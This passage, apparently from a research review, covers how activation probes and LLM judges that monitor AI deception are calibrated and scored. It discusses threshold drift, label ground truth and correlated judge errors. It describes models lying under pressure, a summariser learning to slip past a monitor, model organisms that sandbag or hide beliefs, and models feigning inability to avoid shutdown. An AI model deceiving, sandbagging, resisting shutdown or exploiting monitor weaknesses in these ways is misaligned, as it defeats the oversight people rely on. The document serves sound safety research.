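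In Models Under Pressure and LASR, false alarms stayed below the budget on the test set. The problem was overlap in the scores, with too many positives scoring below the highest-scoring negatives. LASR had the most calibration data of the four, and when Gao later moved more cases into its calibration set, recall did not improve. In Models Under Pressure, both overlap and scarce data seem to have lowered recall. With only 69 negatives, the threshold for the 5% budget had to be the highest score, and the monitor flagged only 0.7% of the negatives in the test set. A larger calibration set would probably have allowed a lower threshold and caught more positives.

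Overlap also explains why the AgentDojo monitor, despite an AUROC of 0.922, caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% budget and only four at 10%. (Gao calculated this AUROC over single attempts, and the others in the table over whole units.) In an exploratory run on LASR, Gao trained a probe to rank well only at low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its false alarms fell. A similar attempt for the 5% budget reduced recall, so the method is not yet reliable.

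The other AgentDojo monitor, which used activations at the last token, failed because the population changed. Its threshold for the 10% budget was the fifth highest of 100 calibration scores, which should have kept the true false-positive rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. On the test set, 14 of 75 negative cases (18.7%) triggered it. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the chance of a count that high would have been about 0.2%. The two sets contained different user tasks, and the calibration tasks were evidently not representative. Adding more calibration tasks of the same kind would have made the threshold more precise but would not have corrected this error.

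The false alarms were also unevenly spread. AgentDojo groups its tasks by setting, and one setting is the chat program Slack. At the 5% budget, the text monitor raised false alarms in 14% of the Slack cases and in under 3% of cases overall, though this is based on only two false alarms.

Gao notes several limits on these results. Gao audited Models Under Pressure and LASR after seeing earlier results on the same benchmarks. Of LASR's 969 test requests, 207 also appeared in its training data, although recall at the 5% budget was nearly the same (71%) on the other 762. AgentDojo had 38 positive cases, two fewer than Gao had planned. Both agent studies used activations from one layer of one seven-billion-parameter model. The false alarm rate also depended on the number of attempts per case. At the 10% budget, the AgentDojo monitor that combined text and activations had a false alarm rate of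 12% with one attempt per case and 20% with ten.

Gao did not choose the four problems at random, so we can't use them to estimate how often activation monitors fail. Also, 80% recall is not a universal standard, and Gao did not measure the consequences of false alarms. Adding activations did help in two problems, raising recall at the 5% budget from 38% to 64% on Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% on LASR.

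### A threshold set on unrelated chat

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their deception probe's threshold using Alpaca because its answers were unlikely to involve deception, which made it safer to count every flagged answer as a false alarm. They chose it over WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, even though WildChat is closer to what a deployed monitor would process.

The team set the threshold so that 1% of the Alpaca answers exceeded it, which makes that rate a setting rather than a test result. If the same model answers more questions like Alpaca's, and nothing about the probe changes, roughly one answer in 100 should raise an alarm. The rate can't be used to predict alarms for WildChat, for another model or for honest answers about wrongdoing.

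The alarm misclassified both honest and deceptive answers. In one role-playing test, an employee who had falsely claimed to have led a project admits this to the manager. This honest answer scored at the 100th percentile of the Alpaca scores, as did a game-show contestant's truthful denial of having seen an episode. A student's answer that invented a family emergency to excuse a late assignment scored at the 98.8th percentile, just below the alarm threshold.

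Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that the probe responds partly to whether a situation has anything to do with deception. If so, the choice of negatives also inflates the recall of 95% to 99%, because a probe that only detected situations in which people tend to lie would separate those deceptive answers from everyday chat very well. The team trained a second probe on honest and deceptive answers from the same kind of role-playing situation, so it could not rely on the type of situation to tell them apart. This probe was much worse at distinguishing deceptive answers from Alpaca answers. The team concluded that their probes were promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

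Harmless calibration prompts, however realistic or numerous, don't measure how many harmful requests a monitor catches. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set the thresholds of seven monitors for harmful requests so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. That many prompts keeps the sampling error in the false positive rate small, but recall still depended heavily on which harmful requests were tested. Karne drew eight responses to each harmful request from the model Gemma-4-31B-IT and separated the requests it answered at least once from those it never answered. On one version of the test set, a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.91 caught 67% of the requests the model never answered but only 21% of those it did answer, where a miss does the most harm.

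### Probes built for production

A probe in a commercial product has to handle many kinds of harmless traffic. When Kramár and colleagues calibrated their probes for Gemini, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The ordinary prompts in the calibration set were unrelated to programming, while those in the test set were all programming requests.

At one fixed threshold, the probe that they selected for further experiments had four quite different false positive rates:

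| Harmless test prompts | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Short programming requests | 0.7% |
| Very long programming requests | 1.2% |
| Short questions about cybersecurity | 6.7% |
| Conversations of several turns about cybersecurity | 11.5% |

Kramár and colleagues list rates for the last group that are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the group contained 61 conversations. With seven false alarms in 61 conversations, the Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate is 6% to 22%.

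Some of the other probe designs did far worse on the long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. One flagged 1.1% of the short programming requests and 82% of the long ones. This design uses the highest values that any tokens in the prompt produce, so a longer prompt gives it more chances to reach the threshold, just as a longer task gives a step-by-step monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. The problem did not show up during calibration because the calibration set contained only short prompts.

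Alfano and colleagues had a large calibration set, with 3,846 harmless transcripts, and set the threshold to flag at most 5% of them. If the transcripts were independent, sampling error would leave the true rate between about 4.3% and 5.7%. On the test set, which mixed the same sources, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless transcripts overall, but the rate differed greatly between sources.

| Source of harmless transcripts | Flagged | Standard error (percentage points) |
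|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attack campaign | 2.5% | 0.7 |
| Deployment data | 6.9% | 0.6 |
| Handshake (outside supplier) | 9.6% | 2.3 |
| Gray Swan (outside supplier) | 19.3% | 8.6 |
| SWE-chat (coding sessions outside the test set) | 0.6% | 0.1 |

The Gray Swan figure is too uncertain to show much, but the difference between the synthetic transcripts and the deployment data is well beyond chance. Anyone who expected a 5% rate in ordinary coding sessions would have overestimated the false alarms about ninefold. Alfano and colleagues calculated the standard errors by resampling the test data with the threshold fixed, so, as they note, the errors leave out the uncertainty from calibration. That omission matters little with 3,846 negatives, but with 20 it would leave out most of the uncertainty.

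Recall also varied by source. At a stricter threshold, set to flag at most 1% of harmless calibration transcripts, the probe caught 92% of harmful synthetic transcripts but 73% of harmful transcripts from deployment data.

### Thresholds after a model update

A threshold can also miss its target false positive rate after a model update, even if the traffic stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with its successor and rescored the same prompts with the same probe and threshold. They tested 16 public model updates, two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

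The largest rise in false alarms, from 1.0% to 15.1%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, with the version trained to follow instructions. Recall rose from 40% to 79%, because harmful prompts scored higher too. AUROC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911. After a later update of the instruction-following version, false alarms fell to about a twentieth of their earlier rate and recall fell from 74% to 37%, while AUROC again changed by less than 0.01.

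An update that raises every score by a similar amount leaves AUROC almost unchanged but pushes many more harmless prompts over the fixed threshold. In Shire and Kim's data, changes in the average and spread of the harmless scores explained most of the change in the false positive rate. They predicted in advance that, across 63 comparisons at various layers, these two numbers would usually give the change in that rate to within a factor of 1.5. The estimate was that close in 57 of the 63 comparisons, but in only 17 of the 22 where the rate had changed substantially.

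It is harder to say how often this would happen in practice. Eight of the ten large rises were in the first group of nine comparisons, mostly between base models and their instruction-following versions. Only three of the other nine comparisons, mostly updates of models that already followed instructions, showed a large change in either direction. The two groups also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. All the models had nine billion parameters or fewer. Shire and Kim also assume that a company would keep the old threshold after replacing a model, but they do not show that any company does this.

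To repair the threshold, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold on the new scores. This required no new labels and returned the average false positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons of the first group. It did not always restore recall. After the Mistral-7B update with the largest rise, recall at the new threshold was 35%, compared with 40% before the update. The method also requires a company to keep the calibration prompts, not just their scores, and those prompts have to resemble the traffic that the probe will monitor.

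## What makes a label ground truth

The calculations so far have assumed that every label is correct. An engineer can use an agent's log to determine whether its report is true. If the agent claims to have emailed a client and the log shows that the email bounced, the claim is false. But the agent may have misread the error message and made an honest mistake. To label the report deceptive, the engineer also has to know what the agent believed when it wrote the report.

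### Five sources of labels

Nobody can observe a model's beliefs and aims directly, so researchers who study deception infer them. They get their labels in five main ways, which they often combine.

| Source of the label | What it establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Training: researchers trained the model to behave this way | The model produces the behaviour, if they tested for it | The model believes the opposite of what it says, and has not just learned which answer goes with which question |
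| Instruction: the prompt told the model to deceive | The model had an order to deceive | The model obeyed, and saying something false on request counts as deception |
| Contradiction: the answer conflicts with one the model gives elsewhere | The model answers differently in the two settings | The neutral answer reflects a belief, and the model kept that belief in the other setting |
| Written reasoning: the model sets out a plan to deceive before answering | The model wrote the plan | The plan influenced the answer, and a model that writes no such plan is honest |
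| Judgement: a person or an LLM judge decided | The judge reached this verdict | The judge had enough information and applied the intended definition |

Psychologists who study human liars also rely heavily on instructions. *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (2026) grades 41 datasets of human deception by the quality of their ground truth. In 22 of them, the experimenters assigned people to lie or tell the truth, but nobody could check the individual statements.

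Some checks are easier with language models, because a researcher can repeat a question without the instruction to deceive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) labels an answer a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model misjudged a statement that it judges correctly without that instruction. This rules out cases where the model disregarded the instruction or could not judge the statement correctly, but the model may still have been playing a role.

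The best-known rule based on contradiction comes from *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). Each of its 1,500 examples concerns one proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to lie about it. The researchers also ask about the proposition neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if it has a yes-or-no answer. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, they record the model as having no belief about it. An LLM judge works out what each reply asserts, and a program then compares the replies. The model counts as lying if its answer under pressure differs from its neutral answer. Evasive replies and omissions don't count as lies.

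Ren and colleagues' definition of lying includes an intention to make someone believe the false statement, but they don't test for that intention. Instead, they tried to write situations in which a false answer could plausibly mislead somebody. When they labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time (Wilson interval about 80% to 91%).

Labels based on contradiction can also be wrong because the answer key is faulty. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) audited a dataset of multiple-choice questions about hazardous science, in which a model's answer counted as a lie if the model answered correctly when asked neutrally but incorrectly under a harmful framing. A second model, trained not to refuse requests, checked the answer key and disagreed with it on 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. A model may be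 more likely to change its answer when the key is wrong or ambiguous, which would put more of these questions among the lies.

### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues find that researchers lack reliable labels for strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They start from the premise that labelling an example this way requires a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. In their usage, a model has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it will do. They then argue that the usual examples of deception have other explanations, such as reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs, which researchers have rarely ruled out.

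A stick insect's body causes false beliefs in predators, but the insect has no plan to deceive them. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs in order to give an opponent a false belief. An experimenter can try to tell these cases apart by changing what the target believes. If the dog keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner, it is probably acting from habit.

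Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to conceal its bias, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some people. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but say that only further experiments could settle the question. The distinction matters for scoring because a detector could catch every case of planned deception and miss every case of habit, and a single recall figure for both would not show this difference.

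Their main example of role-play is a MASK prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After an incident that only the agent knows about, the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, which is a lie by MASK's rule. But it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene in a novel, so it may have been writing a character's lie rather than trying to deceive the user.

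Smith and colleagues tested whether models take such prompts seriously by asking several Google models whether they would be likely to encounter each one in deployment, with system prompts from real applications as a control. Every model except Gemma 3 27B found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than the real ones. Because a yes-or-no question might itself suggest that something is artificial, the team also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's writer. It often guessed an AI researcher for the MASK prompts but rarely for the real ones. Both tests still direct the model's attention to realism, which it might not consider otherwise. The stage directions in the White House answer are better evidence in that respect because the model added them without being asked.

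The evidence for changed beliefs comes from an experiment in which Smith and colleagues used the system prompt to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini normally identifies itself correctly, so a label based on contradiction would count "I am Qwen" as a lie. Yet the team found it very hard to make the model drop the claim. Telling it to stop role-playing was not enough, although the same request almost always ended the roles in MASK. Obedience to the system prompt doesn't explain this, because the model dropped the claim more easily when the prompt was "Pretend you are Qwen." Smith and colleagues conclude that the version without "pretend" changed what the model believed about itself, so its answer was sincere.

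These experiments cover a few models from one company, and they cast doubt on particular datasets rather than on every possible label. But Smith and colleagues give a general reason to expect problems with labels. A biologist can assume that an animal wants food or safety and infer its beliefs from what it does. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, and in an ordinary chat it takes no actions that could contradict its words.

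### Known falsehoods as the target

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds for these problems and find each useful but insufficient. Teams that build deception datasets have since used several of them.

One option is to look for known falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false, without trying to establish intent. These are easier to elicit than strategic deception, and labeling them requires evidence about the model's beliefs but not its goals. Smith and colleagues object that a model's beliefs are also hard to establish. A model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger phrase may believe they are false, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

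Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) develop this approach furthest in *Telling FIBS*, with a dataset of 163,016 transcripts. They count a model as believing a statement if any of three conditions holds: the transcript contains clear evidence for the statement, the model asserts it once they remove a pressure to deny it, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it. Their training data rely mostly on evidence in the transcript. Typically, an assistant gives a wrong answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the assistant says yes. Anyone who reads the transcript can check the label without a theory of the model's motives.

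Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of these labels are wrong. They compared the labels with the verdicts of Claude Fable 5, an LLM judge, so the figure is strictly the rate at which the two labelling methods disagree. The estimate is more credible here than it would be for strategic deception, because the transcript usually contains all the information needed to judge the label.

A rule that labels only falsehoods leaves out other forms of deception, and Hollinsworth and colleagues state that they don't aim to detect deceptive intent or misleading truths. Such a rule can also miss falsehoods if it covers only one proposition. Smith and colleagues describe a MASK example in which a visitor asks a church's AI assistant whether the staff know of any rodents. The model admitted that they did, then invented reassuring details, including that the pests stayed well away from the sanctuary.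 MASK's rule labels this answer honest because it is true on the one proposition being tested. An LLM judge that read the whole transcript labelled it deceptive. Such errors matter more for scoring a detector on individual answers than for MASK's original purpose, which was to compare how often different models lie.

People can also deceive without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, cites the American perjury case of Samuel Bronston. Asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, Bronston replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it wrongly implied that he had never had a personal account.

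Berger wrote three possible answers to each of 97 factual questions: an honest one, a false one and one that was misleading but not false. For the question of what hippopotamuses eat, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. Berger then trained truth probes for three small open-weight models to classify statements as true or false from the models' activations. The probes flagged 79% to 84% of the false answers, 47% to 57% of the misleading ones and 18% to 28% of the honest ones.

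The probe's measured performance therefore depends on what the researcher counts as a positive. The table shows the same verdicts from the Gemma-2-9B probe, scored under three definitions of a positive.

| Positives | Negatives | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Honest answers | 84% | 18% |
| False answers | Honest and misleading answers | 84% | 32% |
| False and misleading answers | Honest answers | 65% | 18% |

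A truth probe should not flag a true statement, so the 65% is a fault only if someone presents the probe as a deception detector. The gap partly depends on the training data. When Berger trained the probes on statements embedded in short dialogues, they flagged 16 to 26 percentage points more of the misleading answers and fewer of the honest ones.

Berger presents these results as a challenge to Smith and colleagues' suggestion that a detector of known falsehoods would also catch strategic deception. Smith and colleagues had added that the detector would miss more cases, and proposed running it on follow-up questions, where a model that had misled someone with a true statement would have to admit it or lie. Berger did not test this. But some models can clearly pick out misleading truths when asked. Gemma, told to deceive without lying and given two examples, chose the misleading answer for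 74 of the 97 questions.

### Labels from written reasoning and from training

A deception label is about as clear as any available when the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive someone. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. They are concerned about the examples with no written plan, because if a researcher labels all of these honest, the negatives will include any deception that the model didn't put into words. A detector that responds only to written plans would then get a perfect score, and nobody could tell it from a detector of deception in general.

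Another option is to train a model organism, a model deliberately given a known behaviour, and take the label from its training. This works only if training instilled the belief as well as the behaviour. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found little evidence of such beliefs in most of them. For three families, including AuditBench, the developers had checked only that the models behaved as intended.

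Asking the models about themselves doesn't solve the problem. Most of AuditBench's model organisms are versions of Llama-3.3-70B. When Cooney and colleagues questioned the ordinary version of that model, it produced false confessions to four of the AuditBench behaviours in 18% to 20% of its answers.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 organisms and combined several sources of labels. One type of organism secretly treats the user as female. It refers to the user's gender in its reasoning but denies knowing it if the user asks. The team kept only lies for which the written reasoning showed the contrary belief. Because they had also trained the models on examples of that reasoning, they then looked for the belief in unfamiliar tasks, such as translating into French a sentence whose verb endings depend on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms behaved as if they held the belief in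 78% of these cases when built on Qwen 3.6 and in 60% when built on Qwen 3.5.

Detectors did much worse on these organisms than on the same base models prompted to lie. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for a probe built with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a new probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?". (When Cooney and colleagues replicated the older probe, they found that its released code had set the threshold using scores for single tokens rather than whole answers. Correcting this reduced its recall on the original role-playing test from 96% to 73%.) Only an LLM judge that read the reasoning still did well, at 0.82. The team attributes part of the judge's success to their labels, because they had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

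They call the underlying problem a circularity. To show that a model organism is lying, researchers must show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. The test set can therefore include only lies that some method can detect, which may exclude the lies that matter most.

Hollinsworth and colleagues reused seven of these organisms, added one of their own and kept their probes from reading the reasoning. AUROC was between 90% and 99.7% for five of the eight, 81% and 83% for the two gender organisms, and 63% for an organism that deliberately does badly at mathematics in English. They argue that the label caused this low score, because the model may not believe it has a hidden goal when it denies having one. When they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, AUROC rose to 93%.

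Yet the mathematics organisms had passed Cooney and colleagues' test of belief most convincingly, by reasoning about underperformance on 94% of unfamiliar problems. Both findings could be right if the belief is active while the model does mathematics but not while it answers questions about itself. A label based on one context would then be wrong in the other. Hollinsworth and colleagues supported their reading with a separate tool for interpreting activations, but they looked for a fault in the label after the probe had failed. Re-examining only the labels that count against a detector can raise its score but not lower it. Testing for the belief before scoring the detector, and in the same context, would avoid this.

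### Cases in the wild and generalisation

Researchers can also study deception that nobody set out to create. Agents are the best candidates because their actions can contradict their words, and Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about them than about chatbots. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang and colleagues compared agents' reports with their actions. But in realistic tasks, a mismatch between the two has more possible innocent explanations, such as confusion or an ambiguous instruction.

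Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on a different kind of natural case, the false answers that some Chinese models give to politically sensitive questions. An LLM judge rated how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood, and the team used only answers rated above 90 or below 10 out of 100. All four probe designs reached an AUROC of at least 98% on every model but the smallest. Excluding the answers in between makes the labels more reliable but probably removes the hardest cases. The judge can identify false answers, but the claim that the model knows they are false rests on what the model presumably learned in training.

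Detectors trained on simple lies might still work on complex ones. Machine learning has some precedents for this. For example, researchers can steer a model's behaviour fairly well using a direction in its activations derived from a single pair of prompts. Smith and colleagues don't predict that the detectors will fail to generalize, but they point out that testing this requires trustworthy examples of strategic deception, which researchers lack.

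A deception probe's results can vary widely between datasets. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested one probe on ten datasets, after training it with the prompts of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Its AUROC was 0.984 on a set in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but 0.374 on MASK's questions about known facts. The second figure is worse than chance, which means honest answers tended to score higher than lies. A different pair of training prompts, chosen after the fact, raised the MASK figure to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception takes several forms and that each needs its own probe. But the two datasets also get their labels in different ways, which could explain some of the difference.

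### Twelve settings and 200,000 labels

A larger test of generalisation had the same ambiguity. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In some settings, models contradicted facts they had stated correctly elsewhere. In others, they played chess badly to avoid a threatened shutdown, agreed with a user's mistake, or misdescribed how they had chosen an answer.

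The first labels came from simple signals, such as whether the model changed its answer under pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed them with access to the ground-truth information for each task, and about 25% of the labels changed. For self-sycophancy, where a model judges a text differently if it is presented as the model's own, 46% of the labels were unstable. One reason is that almost any hint makes a model change some of its answers at random, and the original rule for sycophancy counted every random change towards the user's opinion as a lie.

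The revised labels are not clearly right either, and Hopkins and colleagues write that they find it difficult to trust even their best labels. One of the researchers labelled 65 examples by hand, five or ten from each of seven categories, which did not include self-sycophancy. GPT-5 agreed with 53 of these labels, giving a Wilson interval of 70% to 89% for the agreement rate. The team had also used these examples to choose GPT-5 from five candidate judges, which makes its agreement look slightly better than it is. The runner-up, GPT-4o, agreed with 51. The researchers describe a lie as a statement that the model knows to be false, but their instructions to GPT-5 also listed omissions and technically true but misleading statements.

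They then fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma-3 family to say whether they had lied, using half of the lie types for training. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than prompting the same model without training. Neither longer training nor more varied data closed the gap.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. First, a model may have no access to the causes of its own answers. In one setting, the model learns from examples that a star marks the correct option, picks a wrong option because it has a star, and then justifies the choice without mentioning the star. If it invents that reason in good faith, it has no knowledge of a lie for training to bring out. Second, some of the labelled lies may be reflexes, as Smith and colleagues warned. Third, the prompt may have changed what the model believed, in which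 case the label is wrong and the detector has learned to recognise a change of context. The researchers did not measure how much each explanation contributes. In all three cases, a detector could do well on familiar lie types by learning what each setting looks like. Consistent with this, a detector trained on models that denied being able to read pictures made of text characters also worked on models that played chess badly, another kind of feigned inability.

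The AUROC of 0.95 is not evidence that the labels are correct, because a detector can learn any consistent labelling rule, including its mistakes. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no training. This is better evidence, because it could not have done so if the labels were mostly random. But GPT-5 produced those labels, and the two models may agree because they make the same mistakes. The 65 human labels are too few to tell whether they do.

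## What wrong or missing labels do to measured accuracy

Suppose the engineer tests a probe on 2,000 transcripts, half of them deceptive. The probe classifies 95% of each half correctly, the labels are correct for 90% of each half, and the probe's errors are independent of the labeller's. The labeller marks 1,000 transcripts as deceptive, of which 900 are deceptive and 100 are honest. The probe flags 855 of the 900 and 5 of the 100. Measured recall is therefore 860/1,000 = 86%, nine points below the true recall of 95%.

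More generally, let *v* be the share of transcripts labelled deceptive that really are, *r* the probe's true recall and *f* its true false positive rate. Then

apparent recall = *vr* + (1 − *v*)*f*

Here *v* is the precision of the labels, so it falls when deception is rare. In the engineer's original test set of 20 deceptive and 200 honest transcripts, a labeller who is right 90% of the time would mark about 18 deceptive transcripts and 20 honest ones as deceptive. The same probe's apparent recall would then be 48%.

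Label errors can also raise a detector's measured accuracy if the detector makes the same errors. A probe that copied the labeller exactly would be right 90% of the time but score 100% on the balanced set, ranking above a probe that is right 95% of the time. The better probe would score 95% if all its mistakes were also label errors, and 85% if none were.

An engineer who knew the labels' error rates could calculate a probe's true recall from its measured recall, assuming the probe's errors are independent of the labels' errors. For the copying probe, this gives an impossible 112.5%, which shows that the assumption is wrong. If the errors overlapped less, the result might be believable and the wrong assumption might go unnoticed.

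Errors on this scale are realistic. GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the labels that Hopkins and colleagues had collected, and each change either corrected a label or made a correct one wrong. The error rates of the two sets of labels must therefore add up to at least 25%, so at least one set has an error rate of 12.5% or more.

### Judges that share a detector's mistakes

Errors shared by the labels and the probe are a particular risk when an LLM judge labels the test set. For example, the judge might treat hesitant wording as a sign of deception, and the probe might respond to the same wording. Both would then classify an honest but hesitant report as deceptive and a fluent lie as honest, and the test would count the first error as a true positive and the second as a true negative.

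Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. The team then used one model as a judge, marking the others against its answers. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones.

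Models of quite different design can also disagree with human labels in the same way. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing out any reasoning. On the cases where Jev most confidently disagreed with the human label, 96% of the LLM verdicts matched Jev's answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Some of the human labels may be mistaken, however. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that label noise, or a shared tendency to grade more strictly than people, could explain why the judges agreed with each other more than with the labels on graded scales.

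For the same reason, adding judges may not help much. When Hopkins and colleagues took a majority vote of their five candidate judges, it matched the human annotator on 51 of 65 examples, two fewer than GPT-5 alone.

None of these studies scored an activation probe against a judge's labels, and a probe may share fewer errors with a judge than another language model would. The engineer can check this by having people label a random sample and counting how often the probe repeats the judge's mistakes.

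### Checking only the flagged cases

Often most cases have no label. Suppose the probe flags 100 of 10,000 transcripts, and reviewers read those 100 and confirm that 80 are deceptive. Precision is 80%, but recall is unknown because nobody has read the other 9,900. Recall is 80% if 20 of those are deceptive, but only 10% if 720 are. Calculating recall from the checked transcripts alone would give 80/80, or 100%, an error medical statisticians call verification bias. Any detector with at least one confirmed flag would get the same 100%.

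Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts gives only a rough estimate of recall unless the sample is large. If the reviewers read 300 and find no deception, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the miss rate, or 99 missed transcripts among the 9,900. Recall could then be as low as 80/(80 + 99), or about 45%. If they find one deceptive transcript, the best estimate of recall is 71%, but the Wilson interval for the miss rate corresponds to recall between 30% and 93%. To show that recall is at least 90%, they would have to read about 2,800 unflagged transcripts and find no deception.

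Some teams review only the cases where the detector and the label disagree. This works well if the detector's errors are independent of the label errors. In the balanced example, correcting the labels in those cases would raise the better probe's measured accuracy from 86% to 95.5%, close to the true 95%. But the copying probe always matches its labels, so reviewers would have nothing to check and its measured accuracy would stay at 100%.

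### Correcting a judge's count

Researchers also use LLM judges to estimate how common a behaviour is, for example how often an agent's reports are false. The share of cases that a judge flags is usually wrong as an estimate, but a small set of human labels can correct it. If the true rate is θ, the share flagged is

*p* = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Sensitivity is another name for recall. Solving for θ gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published for disease screening in 1978:

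θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 10% of 5,000 cases. On a separate set with human labels, it flags 45 of 50 positives and 3 of 50 negatives, so its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 94%. Corrected for these errors, the estimated share of positives among the 5,000 cases is (0.10 − 0.06)/(0.90 − 0.06), or 4.8%, less than half the raw 10%.

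This estimate depends heavily on the three false alarms among the 50 labelled negatives, which would also be compatible with a true specificity of 90% or 98%. The corrected rate would be 0% at a specificity of 90%, because false alarms alone would account for every flag, and 9% at a specificity of 98%. Judging more cases would barely improve the estimate's precision, because about 98% of the variance comes from the 50 negatives. Narrowing the margin of error to ±2 percentage points would take about 1,000 labelled negatives.

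Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both sets. For this example, it runs from 0% to about 11%. They also give a rule for dividing the labels between positives and negatives. Under this rule, the example would have about seven negatives for each positive, which would reduce the standard error from 3.8 to 3.0 points with the same 100 labels.

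Labelling 100 random cases by hand and ignoring the judge would have done even better, with a standard error of 2.1 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge does better than using the same labels directly, assuming the judge can label unlimited cases. If the judge is equally accurate on positives and negatives, it must be right at least 85% of the time when the true rate is 50%, and about 96% of the time when the true rate is 5%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

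The correction also fails when the judge flags nothing, because the formula then has nothing to adjust. This happened in a batch of cases described in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges that monitor agents handling customer transactions. When a judge with a recall of about 20% flags one case in ten, the paper estimates that the true rate is between 29% and 56%. It presents this as a rough illustration, because the recall figure is based on types of failure, while the formula requires recall for single turns.

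For rare behaviours, false alarms are the larger problem, and subtracting them requires a very precise estimate of their rate. The error rates must also apply to the content being counted. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that if the judge makes more mistakes on high-risk content, error rates measured on a convenient sample will give the wrong correction.

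### When error rates don't carry over

Researchers often collect the human-labelled positives from scenarios built to provoke the behaviour, because positives are rare in a random sample. In the example above, finding 50 positives by random sampling would have meant reading about 1,000 cases, enough to estimate the rate directly. Researchers then tend to assume that the judge's error rates are the same in the provoked scenarios as in the cases whose rate they want to estimate.

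*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar, and applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to 65,704 pairs. None of the 164 labelled pairs came from two human reviewers, so the study had to assume that the judge's error rates also held for such pairs, which the paper acknowledges. The correction also set any raw rate below 3.2% to zero, because false alarms alone could produce a rate that low.

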